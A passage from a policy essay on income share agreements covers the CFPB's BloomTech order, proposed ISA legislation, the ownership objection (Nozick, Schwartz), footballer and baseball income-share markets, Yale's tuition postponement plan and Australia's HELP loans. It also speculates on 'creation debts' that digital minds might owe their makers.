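The Bureau permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It canceled the contracts of people who had graduated at least a year earlier and had made no payment in the past twelve months. For many earlier graduates who were paying but earned $70,000 or less, it removed the finance charge, so they would pay no more than the original tuition. Both remedies covered only contracts that BloomTech still owned. Current students could withdraw and have their ISAs canceled, switch to an outside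 loan, or stay on the same terms after learning the cost.

BloomTech paid a penalty of $64,235 and Allred paid $100,000. The company's penalty would have been $5 million if it had been able to pay, and the remainder becomes due if its sworn financial statements prove false.

Some lawyers thought the Bureau was reaching too far. *CFPB's Expanding Scope Evident In Coding Bootcamp Fine* (McElroy and Sherman, 2024) described the order as part of a continuing "jurisdictional expansion" into ISAs and for-profit schools, and counted at least three actions over ISAs by then. But most of the harm at BloomTech came from false promises about jobs and teaching. A school that made the same promises while charging tuition in advance would also have deceived its students, whether or not an ISA is a loan.

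### The industry's reply

Funders argue that an ISA, unlike a loan, has no balance. This is true of the contracts that Friedman and Palacios designed, neither of which contains a sum that the graduate could pay off. It is much less true of BloomTech's contract, under which $30,000 fell due on default, or of Better Future Forward's, which has a growing cap. The regulators' case is therefore strongest against the contracts they examined. Their definition of credit might still apply to a school that sold training for an uncapped share of income, because the student would be buying a service and paying for it later.

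An income-contingent loan protects low earners in much the same way as an ISA, but it is still a loan. This counts against the argument that an ISA is not a loan because its funder agrees in advance to take a loss on some people, while a lender expects everyone to repay. Taking a loss on borrowers who earn too little makes a contract gentler, but it does not change what the other borrowers owe.

The industry has a stronger argument when it says that lending rules assume an interest rate. A funder has to state the annual percentage rate before anyone knows what the student will earn. The three graduates' costs ranged from nothing to about 29% a year, so any single figure would mislead at least two of them. BloomTech began giving students disclosures in December 2021, but the Bureau still found them incomplete. When the Bureau calculated BloomTech's finance charge, it used the average paid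 on completed contracts, which a new funder does not have. Showing the cost at several incomes would solve most of this problem. The disclosure form should be improved rather than dropped, because students would be worse off with no figure at all.

Better Future Forward's *Building An Equitable Student Finance System* (2022), which its founder wrote after the settlement, acknowledges the charge that ISAs are "a form of loan in disguise" and the suspicion that funders deny this to avoid oversight. The founder accepts that people can misuse ISAs, like other complicated financial tools, but defends them as a good way to reach students whom the existing system serves badly. A funder can hold these views and still accept a lender's duties.

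### Bills for a separate category

Supporters of ISAs in Congress have tried to write rules specific to them. The first title of the *ISA Student Protection Act of 2023* would have created new consumer protections for these contracts, but the bill did not become law.

A bipartisan bill, the Outcomes-Based Financing for Students Act, followed in June 2026. According to Prentus, a company that works with colleges and training providers, it would create the first federal framework for ISAs and loans with payments that depend on income. The bill would cap required payments at 20% of income and require none from people earning less than 250% of the federal poverty line, or roughly $39,900 in 2026.

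Of the three graduates, the one earning $25,000 would still be exempt and the one earning $40,000 would be just above the threshold. BloomTech's contract would have met both limits, since it took 17% of income, and only from graduates earning more than $50,000. Such limits protect graduates from payments they cannot afford. They do little for a student who pays $24,000 for a $20,000 course after the school has exaggerated the chance of getting a job. The general rules on disclosure and deception matter more in that case.

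### Where the law stands in late 2026

The federal position has weakened more in practice than on paper. The Education Department's notice was still posted in May 2026, with no sign of withdrawal. In August, the CFPB's public summary of its BloomTech order, *BloomTech Inc., d/b/a Bloom Institute of Technology* (2024), carried no note of termination. The Bureau has moved its 2021 press release on Better Future Forward to an archive, with a warning that the content may be outdated, but that warning applies to everything in the archive and does not withdraw the order.

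Banking Dive reports that under Russell Vought, its acting director since 2025, the Bureau has ended several consent orders early, including those against Apple, U.S. Bank, Bank of America and Navy Federal Credit Union. It could do the same for BloomTech. The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Federal Shake-Ups and the Rise of Income Share Agreements* (2026), a law firm's discussion from February, describes an agency that has cut back to the few functions Congress requires, including monitoring markets, keeping a complaint portal and supervising banks with more than $10 billion in assets. An ISA funder is unlikely to be one of those banks.

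But ending an order would not change the statute's definition of credit, and a future director could apply that definition again. By October 2022 the Bureau was treating the question as settled. In a supervisory report in the Federal Register (2022), it described "new private student loan products branded as" ISAs and counted at least several dozen postsecondary institutions that offered them directly.

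States can act without the Bureau, and California is the clearest example because the DFPI's reading of its statute does not depend on federal enforcement. A company that collects ISA payments from Californians needs a license and can lose it for failing to file the required annual report. A funder that operates nationally therefore has to behave like a lender at least in California.

### Has the end of Grad PLUS revived ISAs?

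Grad PLUS, a federal program that let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of attendance, closed to new borrowers on July 1, 2026. According to Blake's *Trump admin's student loan limits push borrowers to private lenders* (2026), most graduate students can now borrow $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total from the government. Students in professional programs can borrow $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. People who already had Grad PLUS loans can keep borrowing for up to three academic years (AJC, *Georgia colleges, students adjust to federal loan program changes*, 2026). A federal judge found that the Education Department defined professional degrees too narrowly, so for now the higher limits also apply to some other fields, including nursing.

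JFF's *Pay It Forward Funds Can Fill One Big Beautiful Bill Loan Gaps* estimates from 2019–20 data that 185,000 graduate students in each graduating class, or 38% of borrowers, will face a new gap in funding. So far the growth in lending has been mainly in ordinary private loans. *Sallie Mae And Navient Miss Earnings As Graduate Student Loan Volume Doubles* (Farrington, 2026) reports that Sallie Mae and Navient's graduate lending doubled in the third quarter of 2026, at average interest rates of 8.75%.

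Private lenders judge borrowers by their credit record, their co-signer and their likely earnings. *Nowhere to turn* (Krupnick, 2026) describes many of them as wary of students in fields that may not pay well, including some in health care. Friedman's argument that equity reaches people who cannot get loans seems to apply directly to these students. Insight Into Academia's *The Promise and Peril of Income-Share Agreements* describes colleges and private providers returning to income share agreements (ISAs) after Purdue University, which ran a prominent program, stopped offering new contracts in 2022. The evidence of renewed interest is reasonably good, but evidence that many more students have signed ISAs is lacking.

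Turner (2026) finds in *Can Private Markets Fill the Gap?* that graduates' earnings rise steeply with the amount borrowed in law and business, but hardly at all in social work, counseling psychology and physical therapy. Suppose two physical therapists each earn $80,000 a year for ten years, but one needed $40,000 for training and the other $120,000. A funder seeking a 6% return would need about 7% of the first therapist's income and just over 20% of the second's. The second share is more than the 2026 bill would allow. The funder would need still more if some graduates paid nothing. An ISA spreads risk among students, but it does not make expensive training worth the price if the training does not raise earnings.

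Treating ISAs as loans may add to the difficulty. Turner also discusses legal barriers to using a program's results to decide who gets a loan and at what price. If an ISA is credit, those barriers probably apply to it too, and Palacios's funders would have less freedom to set terms by school and subject. AEI's *Reconsidering Preferred Lender Lists* asks whether the rules permit colleges to help students find private loans after Grad PLUS. The 2022 notice puts ISAs under those same rules, so colleges that want to guide students toward an ISA funder face a similar question.

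### The created mind as a debtor

No lending law protects a digital mind today, since an AI system cannot legally owe or own anything. Even if that changed, a creation debt would fit the definition of credit badly. A student receives tuition money or a course and pays later, but a digital mind receives neither, because its maker spends the money before the mind exists and then charges the mind for it. The maker could therefore argue, with more reason than BloomTech had, that it never made a loan.

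But that argument also weakens the maker's claim to the money. If the maker lent the mind nothing, it is hard to see what the mind is repaying. If the maker instead says the mind owes it the cost of creation, the mind is a debtor, whatever the contract is called, and has at least as strong a claim to protection as a student who chose to enroll. The protections described next are inferred from the human cases.

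Early repayment would matter more to a digital mind than to a graduate. Suppose a mind costs $30,000 to create and its payment cap is $60,000. If it works quickly enough to pay the full cap after six months, it pays interest at 300% a year. If the rule that the Bureau applied to Better Future Forward covered the mind, and the cap grew from the original cost at 4.5% a year, it could settle the agreement after six months for about $30,700.

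Default would also be more dangerous for a digital mind. BloomTech's graduates could face a demand for $30,000 after one missed payment, but a mind might have to choose between paying its maker and paying to keep running. It would need a lawful way to go bankrupt while keeping enough money to run, much as the Bureau made sure that Better Future Forward would not obstruct students who sought a bankruptcy discharge.

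A maker might also sell the debt, as BloomTech did. If the maker had built the mind carelessly, so that the mind earned less than it should have or suffered in its work, the mind would need the right to raise that complaint against the debt's new owner. The Holder Rule gives students this right, and a rule for creation debts could copy it.

Disclosure is harder to carry over to digital minds. BloomTech had to persuade students through advertisements and websites, and the students could have checked its claims elsewhere. A maker can influence what a mind believes before it reads any contract, including whether it sees the agreement as a debt and whether it thinks the debt is fair. An accurate statement of what the mind owes would be necessary but might not be enough. Someone independent of the maker would probably have to check the terms on the mind's behalf.

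Finally, debtors sometimes need a way out of a contract they should never have had. The Bureau let BloomTech's current students withdraw and have their ISAs canceled, but a mind cannot withdraw from its own creation. The closer precedent is that the Bureau canceled the contracts of graduates with no recent payments as contrary to public policy. Those graduates kept their training and owed nothing more. A mind in the same position would keep running, and its maker would bear the loss.

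## The case that a share in a person is part-ownership

Funders who want to avoid lending law point out that an ISA has no balance to pay off. But a funder who takes a share of whatever comes in, with no fixed sum to collect, looks more like an owner than a lender, and here the asset is a person's working life. Friedman acknowledged this when he wrote of "partial slavery", but he did not explain what the economic equivalence amounted to.

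### How far the comparison with slavery goes

The comparison with slavery holds for earnings. An enslaver took everything a person earned, and a funder with a 4% share takes 4% of what a person earns. For this reason the law professor Jeff Schwartz, in *The Corporatization of Personhood* (2015), accepts that the underlying economics of slavery and income shares differ only in degree.

The comparison with slavery fails in almost every other respect. Enslavers decided where people lived and what work they did, and could punish them, sell them and break up their families. Someone who buys 4% of a graduate's income gets none of these powers.

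Schwartz discusses *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), a Supreme Court case that illustrates the difference between a claim on a worker's wages and power over the worker. Bailey took a $15 advance from an employer and promised to work for him for a year at $12 a month, giving up $1.25 each month to repay the advance. As an income share, that is about 10% for one year, less than BloomTech's 17% for two. But Alabama treated breaking such a contract as a crime, and its courts convicted Bailey and sentenced him to hard labor. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the statute. According to Schwartz, the Court found no fault with exchanging an advance for part of a worker's wages, but held that the threat of punishment for quitting made the arrangement forced labor.

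Friedman's equivalence does show that a funder and a part-owner would want the same things. Both gain when the person works more, moves to a better-paid job or puts off having children, and both lose when the person takes a year off. A funder therefore has a reason to want an owner's powers, even if the contract grants none. Schwartz expects market pressure to push investors toward larger shares and more control as the business grows.

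### Nozick's nation of shareholders

In "Demoktesis", a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines where such sales might end. Everyone begins with full rights over themselves, under a state that does little more than protect them from force and fraud. People then sell particular rights for cash. One buyer gets the right to decide which drugs the seller may use, another where the seller may buy certain services, and another what part of the seller's income goes to causes the seller may not support. Nozick calls this last one a tax right.

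In Nozick's account, investors trade stock in these rights, and some build up large holdings. People dislike living under a few big shareholders, so they keep trading until each person owns one share in everyone, including themselves. Under this arrangement, which Nozick calls "ownership of the people, by the people, and for the people", a meeting of all the shareholders decides how each of them may live.

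Nozick's target was the modern democratic state, which he thought had much the same powers as that meeting. His story also helps in judging ISAs, because it treats ownership of a person as a bundle of rights that people can sell one at a time. An ISA transfers something like the tax right in the story, but not the others. The story also shows, however, that a series of small, voluntary sales can leave someone with almost no say over their own life. Spreading the shares among many investors does not help much, since one vote among millions gives the person very little control.

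The same chapter includes a tale about a slave whose conditions improve in stages. At one stage the master lets his slaves live and work wherever they like if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. He can still call them back in an emergency, change the fraction, and forbid pastimes such as mountain climbing that threaten his returns. By the last stage the slaves have formed something like a democracy, and Nozick asks at which point the story stopped being about a slave.

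If the master gave up those powers, his claim would be an ISA at a very high rate, about 43%. If he kept them and cut the rate to 4%, the people paying it would still be his slaves. The size of the share affects how well they live but has little bearing on whether anyone owns them.

### What the law makes of the objection

Courts already have a method for telling lenders from owners, though they developed it for companies. US tax law treats interest and dividends differently, so courts have to decide whether someone who put money into a business holds debt or equity. Classic debt is an unconditional promise to pay a fixed sum by a fixed date, with interest, whatever the borrower earns. The return on equity depends on profits, and equity often comes with a vote.

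In *The New "Human Equity" Transactions* (2014), the law professors Oei and Ring suggest applying this method to contracts offered by companies such as Upstart and Pave, which let people raise money by selling a percentage of their future earnings. They conclude that we must then consider whether the contracts are, in substance, "ownership interests in human persons". In their longer article, *Human Equity?* (2015), they discuss whether such contracts are modern indentured servitude or a breakthrough in finance. They do not think one answer fits all of them, and they oppose a single set of rules. They want regulators to treat each contract like the familiar arrangement it most resembles economically.

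That approach suits a market whose terms vary so much, but someone signing a new kind of contract may not know which rules protect them until a regulator or court has compared it with something else. Oei (2016), in *Regulatory Gray Areas, Uncertainty, and "Human Equity"*, is not greatly troubled by this. She points out that legal uncertainty can usefully slow down a deal that may be harmful, and that people who already dislike ISAs will mind the delay least.

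Schwartz asks whether the Constitution forbids these contracts. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court takes slavery to mean the institution that existed in the United States at the time of the Civil War, and involuntary servitude to mean work compelled by physical force or the law. An ISA does not compel work. If a contract required a graduate to look for a suitable job, a court could award damages for breach but would not order the graduate to work.

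Congress also banned peonage, or forced work to pay off a debt, in 1867. Schwartz argued that the wording of this ban does not cover income shares because they are not debts. Six years after his article, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to treat ISAs as credit, which weakens that argument. His argument from *Bailey* still holds, because a graduate who stops paying faces a debt collector or a lawsuit but not prison.

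Schwartz takes the moral objection more seriously than the constitutional one. Selling shares in people may encourage everyone to see people as investments, and the history of American slavery makes it especially disturbing for white investors to own part of what Black graduates earn. He thinks the most worrying feature is that funders set a separate price for each person. But employers, colleges and lenders also judge people by their prospects, and reasonable people disagree about whether an investor's price is any worse. Schwartz doubts that anyone can settle this in the abstract, so he asks which terms make a contract more degrading.

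### A tax takes a share too

One reply to the ownership objection is that governments also take a share of people's earnings, yet few taxpayers think the state partly owns them. An income tax often takes more than an ISA, lasts for life, and applies to people who never agreed to it.

Robert Nozick's views imply that an income share agreement (ISA) is a form of part-ownership, and an acceptable one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he wrote that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labor and gives other people a property right in the taxpayer. But he also believed that a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, so his complaint about taxation was that the taxpayers had not consented. Most people would reject his claim about taxes, his claim about slavery, or both. His position is still a reminder that an ISA could be voluntary and also be a form of ownership.

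The comparison with tax proves that a claim on income is not enough to make someone an owner, but it does not show that a private funder is as harmless as a government. Citizens can vote on their tax rates and use the roads and schools that taxes pay for, while a graduate has no vote on the funder's share and gets nothing more from the funder after the training ends.

Another reply is that ISAs end, usually within ten or twenty years, and that the funder gives no orders in the meantime. Gillespie notes in *Taking the Reins* (2020) that Purdue University's contract gave the funder no rights over a student's education, training or employment. Bills introduced in Congress in 2014, 2017 and 2019 would all have required ISAs to rule out this kind of interference.

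Gillespie thinks Congress should leave students free to agree to give a funder some control. Many students who choose ISAs are the first in their families to attend college, and their parents tend to be less involved in decisions about it. A funder with a stake in the student's success could offer guidance that the family cannot. This is a good argument for funders giving advice, but control goes further than advice only when the student has heard the advice and disagrees. In that case, the funder's interest is in the student's income, which may not be what the student cares about most. BloomTech's plan to profit by placing fewer than half of its students in good jobs also gives reason to doubt that a funder's stake always matches the student's.

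### Four features that turn a claim into ownership

These replies work for the ISAs that most students sign, but they would fail if the funder could give orders or if the contract never ended. Schwartz names control, long duration and trading as terms that make these contracts resemble ownership. The lack of a right to buy oneself out also does so, because a person who can always end the claim at a known price has final control over it.

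Cuba under Spanish rule shows why the price has to be known. Enslaved people there could agree on a price for their freedom and pay it in installments. After the first payment, the owner could not raise the price, even if the person had learned a trade and become more valuable. Without that rule, anyone who worked harder to buy their freedom would have raised its price.

The table sets out the four features, along with the limits that Schwartz would put in law.

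| Feature | Closer to a claim on money | Closer to ownership | Schwartz's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rights | The funder has no say over work or life | The funder can choose or veto jobs | Any control terms expire after five years |
| Duration | A few years | A whole career or longer | Twenty years |
| Resale | The original funder keeps the claim | Strangers trade the claim on an exchange | No resale |
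| Buy-out | The person can leave at a price fixed in advance | The person cannot leave | None, but no payment on income more than 30% above the forecast |

Schwartz would also cap the share of income a person can sell at about 35%. He sees no reason for anyone to sell more than half unless they were desperate, and suspects the same is true somewhat below half.

Schwartz's limit on control is the weakest of these. It would let a funder veto a graduate's choice of job for five years, which would cover the full term of BloomTech's contracts. He chose a time limit because nobody can list every harmful form of control in advance. A simpler rule would follow the bills in Congress and allow no control at all. The other three features make a claim on income more burdensome, but a funder who can give orders has part of what an enslaver had, even if the share is small and the term is short.

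Palacios expected resale to get students better terms. Schwartz accepts that banning resale would cost students some money, but he thinks a ban is worth it to avoid a market in which people's names and photographs appear next to a changing price.

A buy-out option is useful only to people who can afford it. Pave let people leave by paying five times what they had raised. In Schwartz's example, someone Pave expected to earn $200,000 a year could raise about $14,000 by selling 1% of their income for ten years, so leaving would cost about $70,000. Someone who bought themselves out at the start would save money only if they went on to earn more than about $700,000 a year, three and a half times the forecast.

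### When investors owned shares in footballers

Professional football (soccer) had a large market in people's economic value for many years, especially in South America, Portugal and Spain. When a player under contract moves to a new club, the new club usually pays the old one a transfer fee. Under third-party ownership, an investor paid a club for a share of a player's "economic rights", meaning a percentage of any future transfer fee. The club kept his registration and continued to employ him. If an investor paid €2 million for 40% of a player's economic rights and the club later sold him for €20 million, the investor received €8 million.

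The investor had a claim on the club's income and took nothing from the player's wages. But the investor got paid only if another club bought the player before his contract ended, because after that he could leave for free. So an investor who held only a right to money had a strong reason to make the player change clubs, whether or not the player wanted to.

Some investors in footballers had power over clubs as well. In 2007 the Premier League fined West Ham United £5.5 million over its signings of the Argentine players Carlos Tevez and Javier Mascherano, because the companies that owned the players' economic rights could influence the club's decisions. FIFA, football's world governing body, then banned contracts that gave outsiders such influence.

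The ban on influence did not settle the matter, because influence is hard to prove. In 2012 the investment fund Doyen Sports paid €3 million for 75% of the economic rights to the defender Marcos Rojo when he joined Sporting Lisbon. Two years later Sporting sold him to Manchester United for €20 million, accused Doyen of forcing the sale, and refused to pay the fund its share. In 2015 the Court of Arbitration for Sport sided with Doyen.

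By then FIFA had banned the money claims as well. Since May 2015, no club or player may give a third party a share of a future transfer fee. FIFA wanted to protect players and the integrity of competitions, which would be in doubt if one investor had stakes in players on both sides of a match. Michel Platini, then president of UEFA, European football's governing body, called third-party ownership a type of slavery. FIFA later clarified that a player is not a third party to his own transfer, so he can own a share of the fee a club pays for him.

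The ban is still in dispute. Doyen and a Belgian club, RFC Seraing, challenged it in court, and in August 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice held that European courts must be able to review the sports tribunal's ruling against the club. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

Third-party ownership did badly on all four features. Investors could resell their stakes and sometimes had real control. Their claim ended with the player's contract, but a club that wanted to keep selling his rights could offer him a new contract. The player often had no part in the agreement, so he could not buy himself out of it. FIFA tried for several years to ban only investors' control, then banned their financial stakes too. This suggests that the two are hard to separate when the investor profits from a particular decision about someone's career. A graduate's funder has less reason to interfere,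 because it profits from higher pay in general.

### Shares in a baseball career

*The Celebrity Stock Market* (Schwartz, 2019) describes Fantex, a company that paid American football players millions of dollars for a percentage of everything they would ever earn on and off the field. Members of the public could then buy stock that tracked those earnings. The running back Arian Foster agreed to sell 20% of his future income for $10 million. Since the claim had no end date, it would have continued after his death if companies were still paying to use his name.

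Fantex failed as a business, but Victoria Schwartz argues that the law should allow such markets, with limits on the contracts, because aspiring entertainers and athletes have few ways to raise money and older methods, such as record deals, have their own problems. The case for ISAs is harder to make when they are compared with the loans students can get.

Big League Advance buys shares in baseball players while they are in the minor leagues, where pay is low and most players never reach the majors. It pays the player a lump sum for a percentage of his future major league earnings, often close to 10%. A player who never makes the majors keeps the money and owes nothing.

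The company does not tell players where to play or for how long. Its contracts come closer to ownership in their duration, because the claim covers a player's earnings over his major league career and is not capped at a multiple of the advance.

Two baseball players have sued the company that bought shares of their future pay. Francisco Mejía, a catcher from the Dominican Republic, received $360,000 for 10% of his major league pay. He sued in 2018, claiming that the company took advantage of him when his family needed money for his mother's medical care, but later dropped the case. Fernando Tatis Jr. signed with the company at 18 and, according to his complaint, received $2 million for 10% of his earnings. In 2021 he agreed to a $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres, which would make the company's share of that contract alone $34 million, seventeen times the advance. He sued in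 California in June 2025, asking the court to void his agreement with the company as an illegal loan from an unlicensed lender. The company says it does not make loans, since players who fail to reach the majors pay nothing.

The company needs payments like Tatis's to cover its losses on players who never made it, just as the funder of the three graduates needed the high earner's payments. But a payment of seventeen times the advance seems hard to justify when a buy-out clause would have given him a way out. Even one as expensive as Pave's would have let him leave for $10 million.

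Mejía argued that his deal was unfair and Tatis that his was a loan, both arguments that consumers can use against a bad deal. American law has no rule against owning part of someone's career, so a court can strike down a deal over its price or paperwork without considering whether a person should be able to sell that much of their future.

Newer companies have taken different lessons from this. Commonwealth's contracts with athletes last a few years, cap the total repayment and let the athlete buy themselves out. Finlete has bought a share of one baseball prospect's top-level income for the 25 years after his debut, with no apparent cap.

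### When the funder holds the mind itself

Each of these investors had to deal with someone who could walk away. Fantex could not confine Foster, and an investor who wanted a footballer to change clubs still needed his cooperation. A digital mind runs on a computer that somebody owns, from code that somebody stores. If the funder controls both, it will have more control over the mind than any of these investors had over a person, even if the contract grants only a modest income share. This is an inference from the human cases, as no court has dealt with such a contract.

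Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or kill a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside knowing. In their view, pirating a digital mind's software could amount to kidnapping. A maker that holds the code and the hardware could get the mind to comply without doing any of these things. The mind would know that its maker could slow it down, edit it or switch it off, so it would have good reason to agree to whatever the maker suggested.

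The control would also make the financial terms meaningless. The mind in the earlier example earned $50,000 and had $12,000 left after paying its maker 16% and covering $30,000 in running costs. If the maker is also the only supplier of its computing power, it can raise those costs to $42,000, which leaves the mind with nothing even though the maker has kept to the agreed 16%. Employers once did something similar by overcharging workers who had to shop at the company store.

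The other three features change as well. The maker would still hold the code after the contract ended. A buy-out would cancel the debt without letting the mind leave. Resale would be more serious because a maker that sold its computers and files would sell the mind along with its debt, which no investor can do with a graduate.

A creation debt could therefore resemble an ordinary ISA only if the law separated the funder from the host. The mind would need a right to move to another company's computers, so that no single supplier could set its running costs. Its maker would have to hand over the code or place it with an independent custodian, and lose the right to edit or run it. The maker could keep a claim on some of the mind's earnings, with a time limit and a buy-out price the mind could realistically pay.

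Somebody would also have to check that the maker had not kept a private copy, which is harder than checking a graduate's tax return. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector. It could search a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its source code would be open so that everyone could verify how it worked. No such inspector exists, and until one does, a mind would have to take its maker's word that it had given up control.

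## The case for a public or common pool

Most objections to part-ownership concern an investor who profits from one person. Some economists would still have students pay according to what they earn, but the money would go to the government or to a fund that many students share instead of to an investor. Nobody could then buy or sell a stake in one person's career, or use it to steer that career.

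### Friedman's state scheme

Friedman preferred private funders, but he proposed a public version in case administrative costs kept them out. A single state would face the same tracking costs as an insurance company, so he wanted the federal government to run the program and collect the payments along with income tax. It would advance a limited sum each year to anyone who met minimum standards and spent the money at a recognized institution. In return, recipients would pay *x* percent of their earnings above *y* dollars for each $1,000 they received.

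The three graduates in the earlier example each received $10,000 and earn $25,000, $40,000 and $100,000. If *y* is $30,000 and the government wants a return of 4.7% a year over 40-year careers, it would have to charge about 0.21% for each $1,000 received, so each graduate would owe 2.1% of any earnings above $30,000. The middle earner would pay about $210 a year and the high earner about $1,470. The high earner would pay seven-eighths of the total, a larger share than under the ISA.

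Friedman wanted the scheme to pay for itself because he objected to plain subsidies. If training were free, students would take it even if it raised their pay by less than it cost, and taxpayers would pay for it while graduates kept the gains. "The really serious problem," he wrote, was that politics might turn his scheme into a subsidy anyway. In the example, a government could please voters by raising *y* to $40,000. The middle earner would then owe nothing, and unless *x* rose too, the scheme would collect only three-quarters of what it needed.

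Friedman also saw a flaw unrelated to politics, because the government can take a share of a person's pay but not of their enjoyment of the work. Suppose doctors would choose research over private practice if both paid the same. Private practice then has to pay more to attract them, and the government takes a share of the extra. Too many doctors therefore go into research, the government has to raise *x* to make up the lost revenue, and fewer people train.

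In lecture slides, Barr (2022) classifies Friedman's plan as equity finance because payments run until death or retirement and people with higher lifetime earnings repay more. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom later adopted income-contingent loans instead. Before any of them did, Yale University tried a plan between the two.

### Yale's experiment

In *The Yale Tuition Postponement Seminar* (1972), the proceedings of a meeting for other universities, Yale's comptroller, Albert Buesking, describes how Yale came to adopt tuition postponement. A national plan from Jerrold Zacharias, who chaired a presidential panel on education, reached Congress but went no further, probably because public and private universities could not agree. The Ford Foundation then tried to start a joint experiment with 22 institutions, but they could not prepare their plans in time. Yale had run deficits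 for five years and needed to raise tuition, so it went ahead with its own plan in 1971. Duke University ran a smaller experiment.

Yale's Tuition Postponement Option let students postpone paying only the increases in tuition. For each $1,000 they postponed, they would pay 0.4% of their income every year for up to 35 years. A student who postponed $5,000 would owe 2% a year, or $400 on an income of $20,000. The minimum payment was $29 a year for each $1,000, which over 35 years would return the original sum without interest.

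The unusual part of the plan was its collective debt. Everyone who began paying in the same year belonged to one group, and each member paid until the whole group had cleared its debt, with interest. Yale expected this to take 26 or 27 years and agreed to take the loss on anything a group still owed after 35. It did not aim to make a profit. It borrowed from banks at short-term rates and passed on the interest, plus up to 1% for administration. A member could leave early by paying 150% of the sum they had postponed, with interest on the whole amount.

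The economist James Tobin, who advised Yale on the plan and later won a Nobel Prize, compared it to fire insurance. People whose houses never burn down pay for those whose houses do, and they don't think of themselves as subsidizing anyone. Tobin admitted that the comparison had limits, since some graduates would choose low-paid work partly because Yale and the tax authorities would take so much of any higher pay. He still defended the redistribution, arguing that colleges already charged rich parents more than poor ones, and that the plan did the same to students based on what they later earned.

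Tobin joked that the name "tuition postponement" avoided the "dirty words" loan and borrowing. Yale nonetheless gave participants a truth-in-lending statement and had them sign a form confirming that someone had explained the plan. Fifty years later, Better Future Forward left out such disclosures.

By late October 1971, 1,350 students, nearly a quarter of the university, were receiving $1,000,000 in loans, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971). Tobin understood why the length of the commitment alarmed some students, and imagined one thinking, "God, I am signing away my life for thirty-five years." He hoped the payment groups would hold reunions where members could urge one another "on to greater incomes and harder work".

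### How the pool came apart

Yale offered every student the same terms, so the students who expected to earn the most had the most reason to stay out. Those who joined could still leave before graduation by repaying their loans with ordinary interest, or buy themselves out later.

Even if members must pay 150% of their debt to leave the pool, a buy-out could still hurt those who stay. Suppose three members each owe $1,000, and their future payments are worth $400, $600 and $2,000 today. Together, these payments would exactly clear the group's debt. If the high earner leaves by paying $1,500, the other two must pay the remaining $1,500 instead of $1,000.

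Interest rates were another danger. Tobin's forecast assumed that the interest rate would stay three percentage points above the growth rate of graduates' pay. If a group's total pay grows steadily, a gap of four points would stretch repayment from 26 or 27 years to about 33, and a gap of five points would stretch it to nearly 50. Tobin chose a variable rate because interest rates and pay tend to rise and fall together. But if rates rose faster than pay, graduates would first have to pay for longer, and Yale would lose money only after 35 years.

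About 3,300 students had joined by the time Yale closed the plan in 1978, according to the Yale Daily News. Inflation, changes in tax law and defaults kept the groups' debts high, and the wealthier members bought their way out. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option* adds that Yale struggled to keep in contact with graduates and get them to report their incomes. Some alumni complained about subsidizing less successful classmates, and some threatened to sue. In 1999 Yale agreed that members who had paid regularly could stop in 2001, several years early for most groups. It also refunded the extra they had paid because of a 1986 tax change, and took on the remaining debts.

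Yale's president, Richard Levin, called the plan "an experiment that had good intentions but several design flaws". The provost, Alison Richard, pointed out that "everyone shares the consequences of some people defaulting". Frank Patton, who had dropped out of Yale and defaulted, said that the university wanted more students from poorer families "but didn't want to pay for it".

The plan's main weakness is the one Patton complained about. Yale wanted to stay open to students without money, but it charged the losses to the students who had needed to borrow, including those who had done only moderately well. Students whose families paid full tuition in advance contributed nothing. A wider pool that people could not easily leave would have spread the cost more fairly.

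### Australia's loans

Australia introduced its Higher Education Contribution Scheme in 1989 and now calls it the Higher Education Loan Program, or HELP. The government lends students money and collects repayments through the tax system. It keeps a separate balance for each student, who is liable only for their own debt.

Using the tax system solves much of the reporting problem that Yale had. The tax office already knows what most people earn. It also adds back investment losses, fringe benefits and some retirement contributions, so people can't use these to make their income look smaller.

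Until 2025, a borrower who reached the threshold paid a percentage of their whole income. In 2024–25, someone earning A$94,503 paid 5%, or A$4,725. Earning one more dollar raised their rate to 5.5% and their repayment by A$473. Since July 2025, most borrowers have paid only on what they earn above the threshold, as in Friedman's formula. For 2026–27, the Australian Taxation Office's *About minimum compulsory repayment income and rates* gives a threshold of A$69,528. Borrowers pay 15 cents of each dollar between that and A$129,717 and 17 cents of each dollar above, except that those earning more than A$186,050 pay 10% of their whole income. A person earning A$80,000 now pays about A$1,570, compared with A$3,200 under the 2024–25 rates.

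HELP charges no interest above inflation. The balance rises each June in line with consumer prices or wages, whichever grew more slowly. The increase was 2.8% in 2026. The 2023 increase was originally 7.1%, but the government later changed the rule and cut it to 3.2%, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Study and training loan indexation rates*.

Parliament went further in July 2025 and cut everyone's remaining balance by 20%. This removed more than A$16 billion of debt for over three million people, according to the Australian Department of Education's *HELP indexation and debt reduction*. The cut did not lower anyone's compulsory repayment that year, because repayments depend on income, but it lets people finish sooner. People with big debts who will eventually repay them therefore gain the most, while someone who never earns enough to clear the balance may gain nothing.

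These changes look like the drift toward subsidy that Friedman feared. In 2025–26 the government also raised the repayment threshold from A$56,156 to A$67,000, which costs taxpayers more because borrowers repay more slowly and the loans carry no real interest. But voters may reasonably want graduates to pay less. Friedman's objection is strongest when people who never went to university pay for graduates who earn more than they do.

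### Who covers the shortfall

Bill Clinton, a former participant in Yale's plan, made income-contingent loans a centerpiece of his 1992 presidential campaign, and the U.S. government was offering them by 1994. The newest version, the Repayment Assistance Plan, opened on July 1, 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Student Loan Provisions* (2026), payments depend on income and family size, with a minimum of $10 a month. If an on-time payment does not cover the month's interest, the government waives the rest. It also reduces the principal by the amount of the payment, up to $50.

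A borrower who owes $30,000 at 6.5% accrues $162.50 of interest a month. When the borrower makes a required payment of $40, the government waives the other $122.50 of interest and takes $40 off the principal, so for payments this small the plan is in effect an interest-free loan. Australia's system is easier on people with very low incomes, who pay nothing, but an American borrower who pays on time will always see the balance fall.

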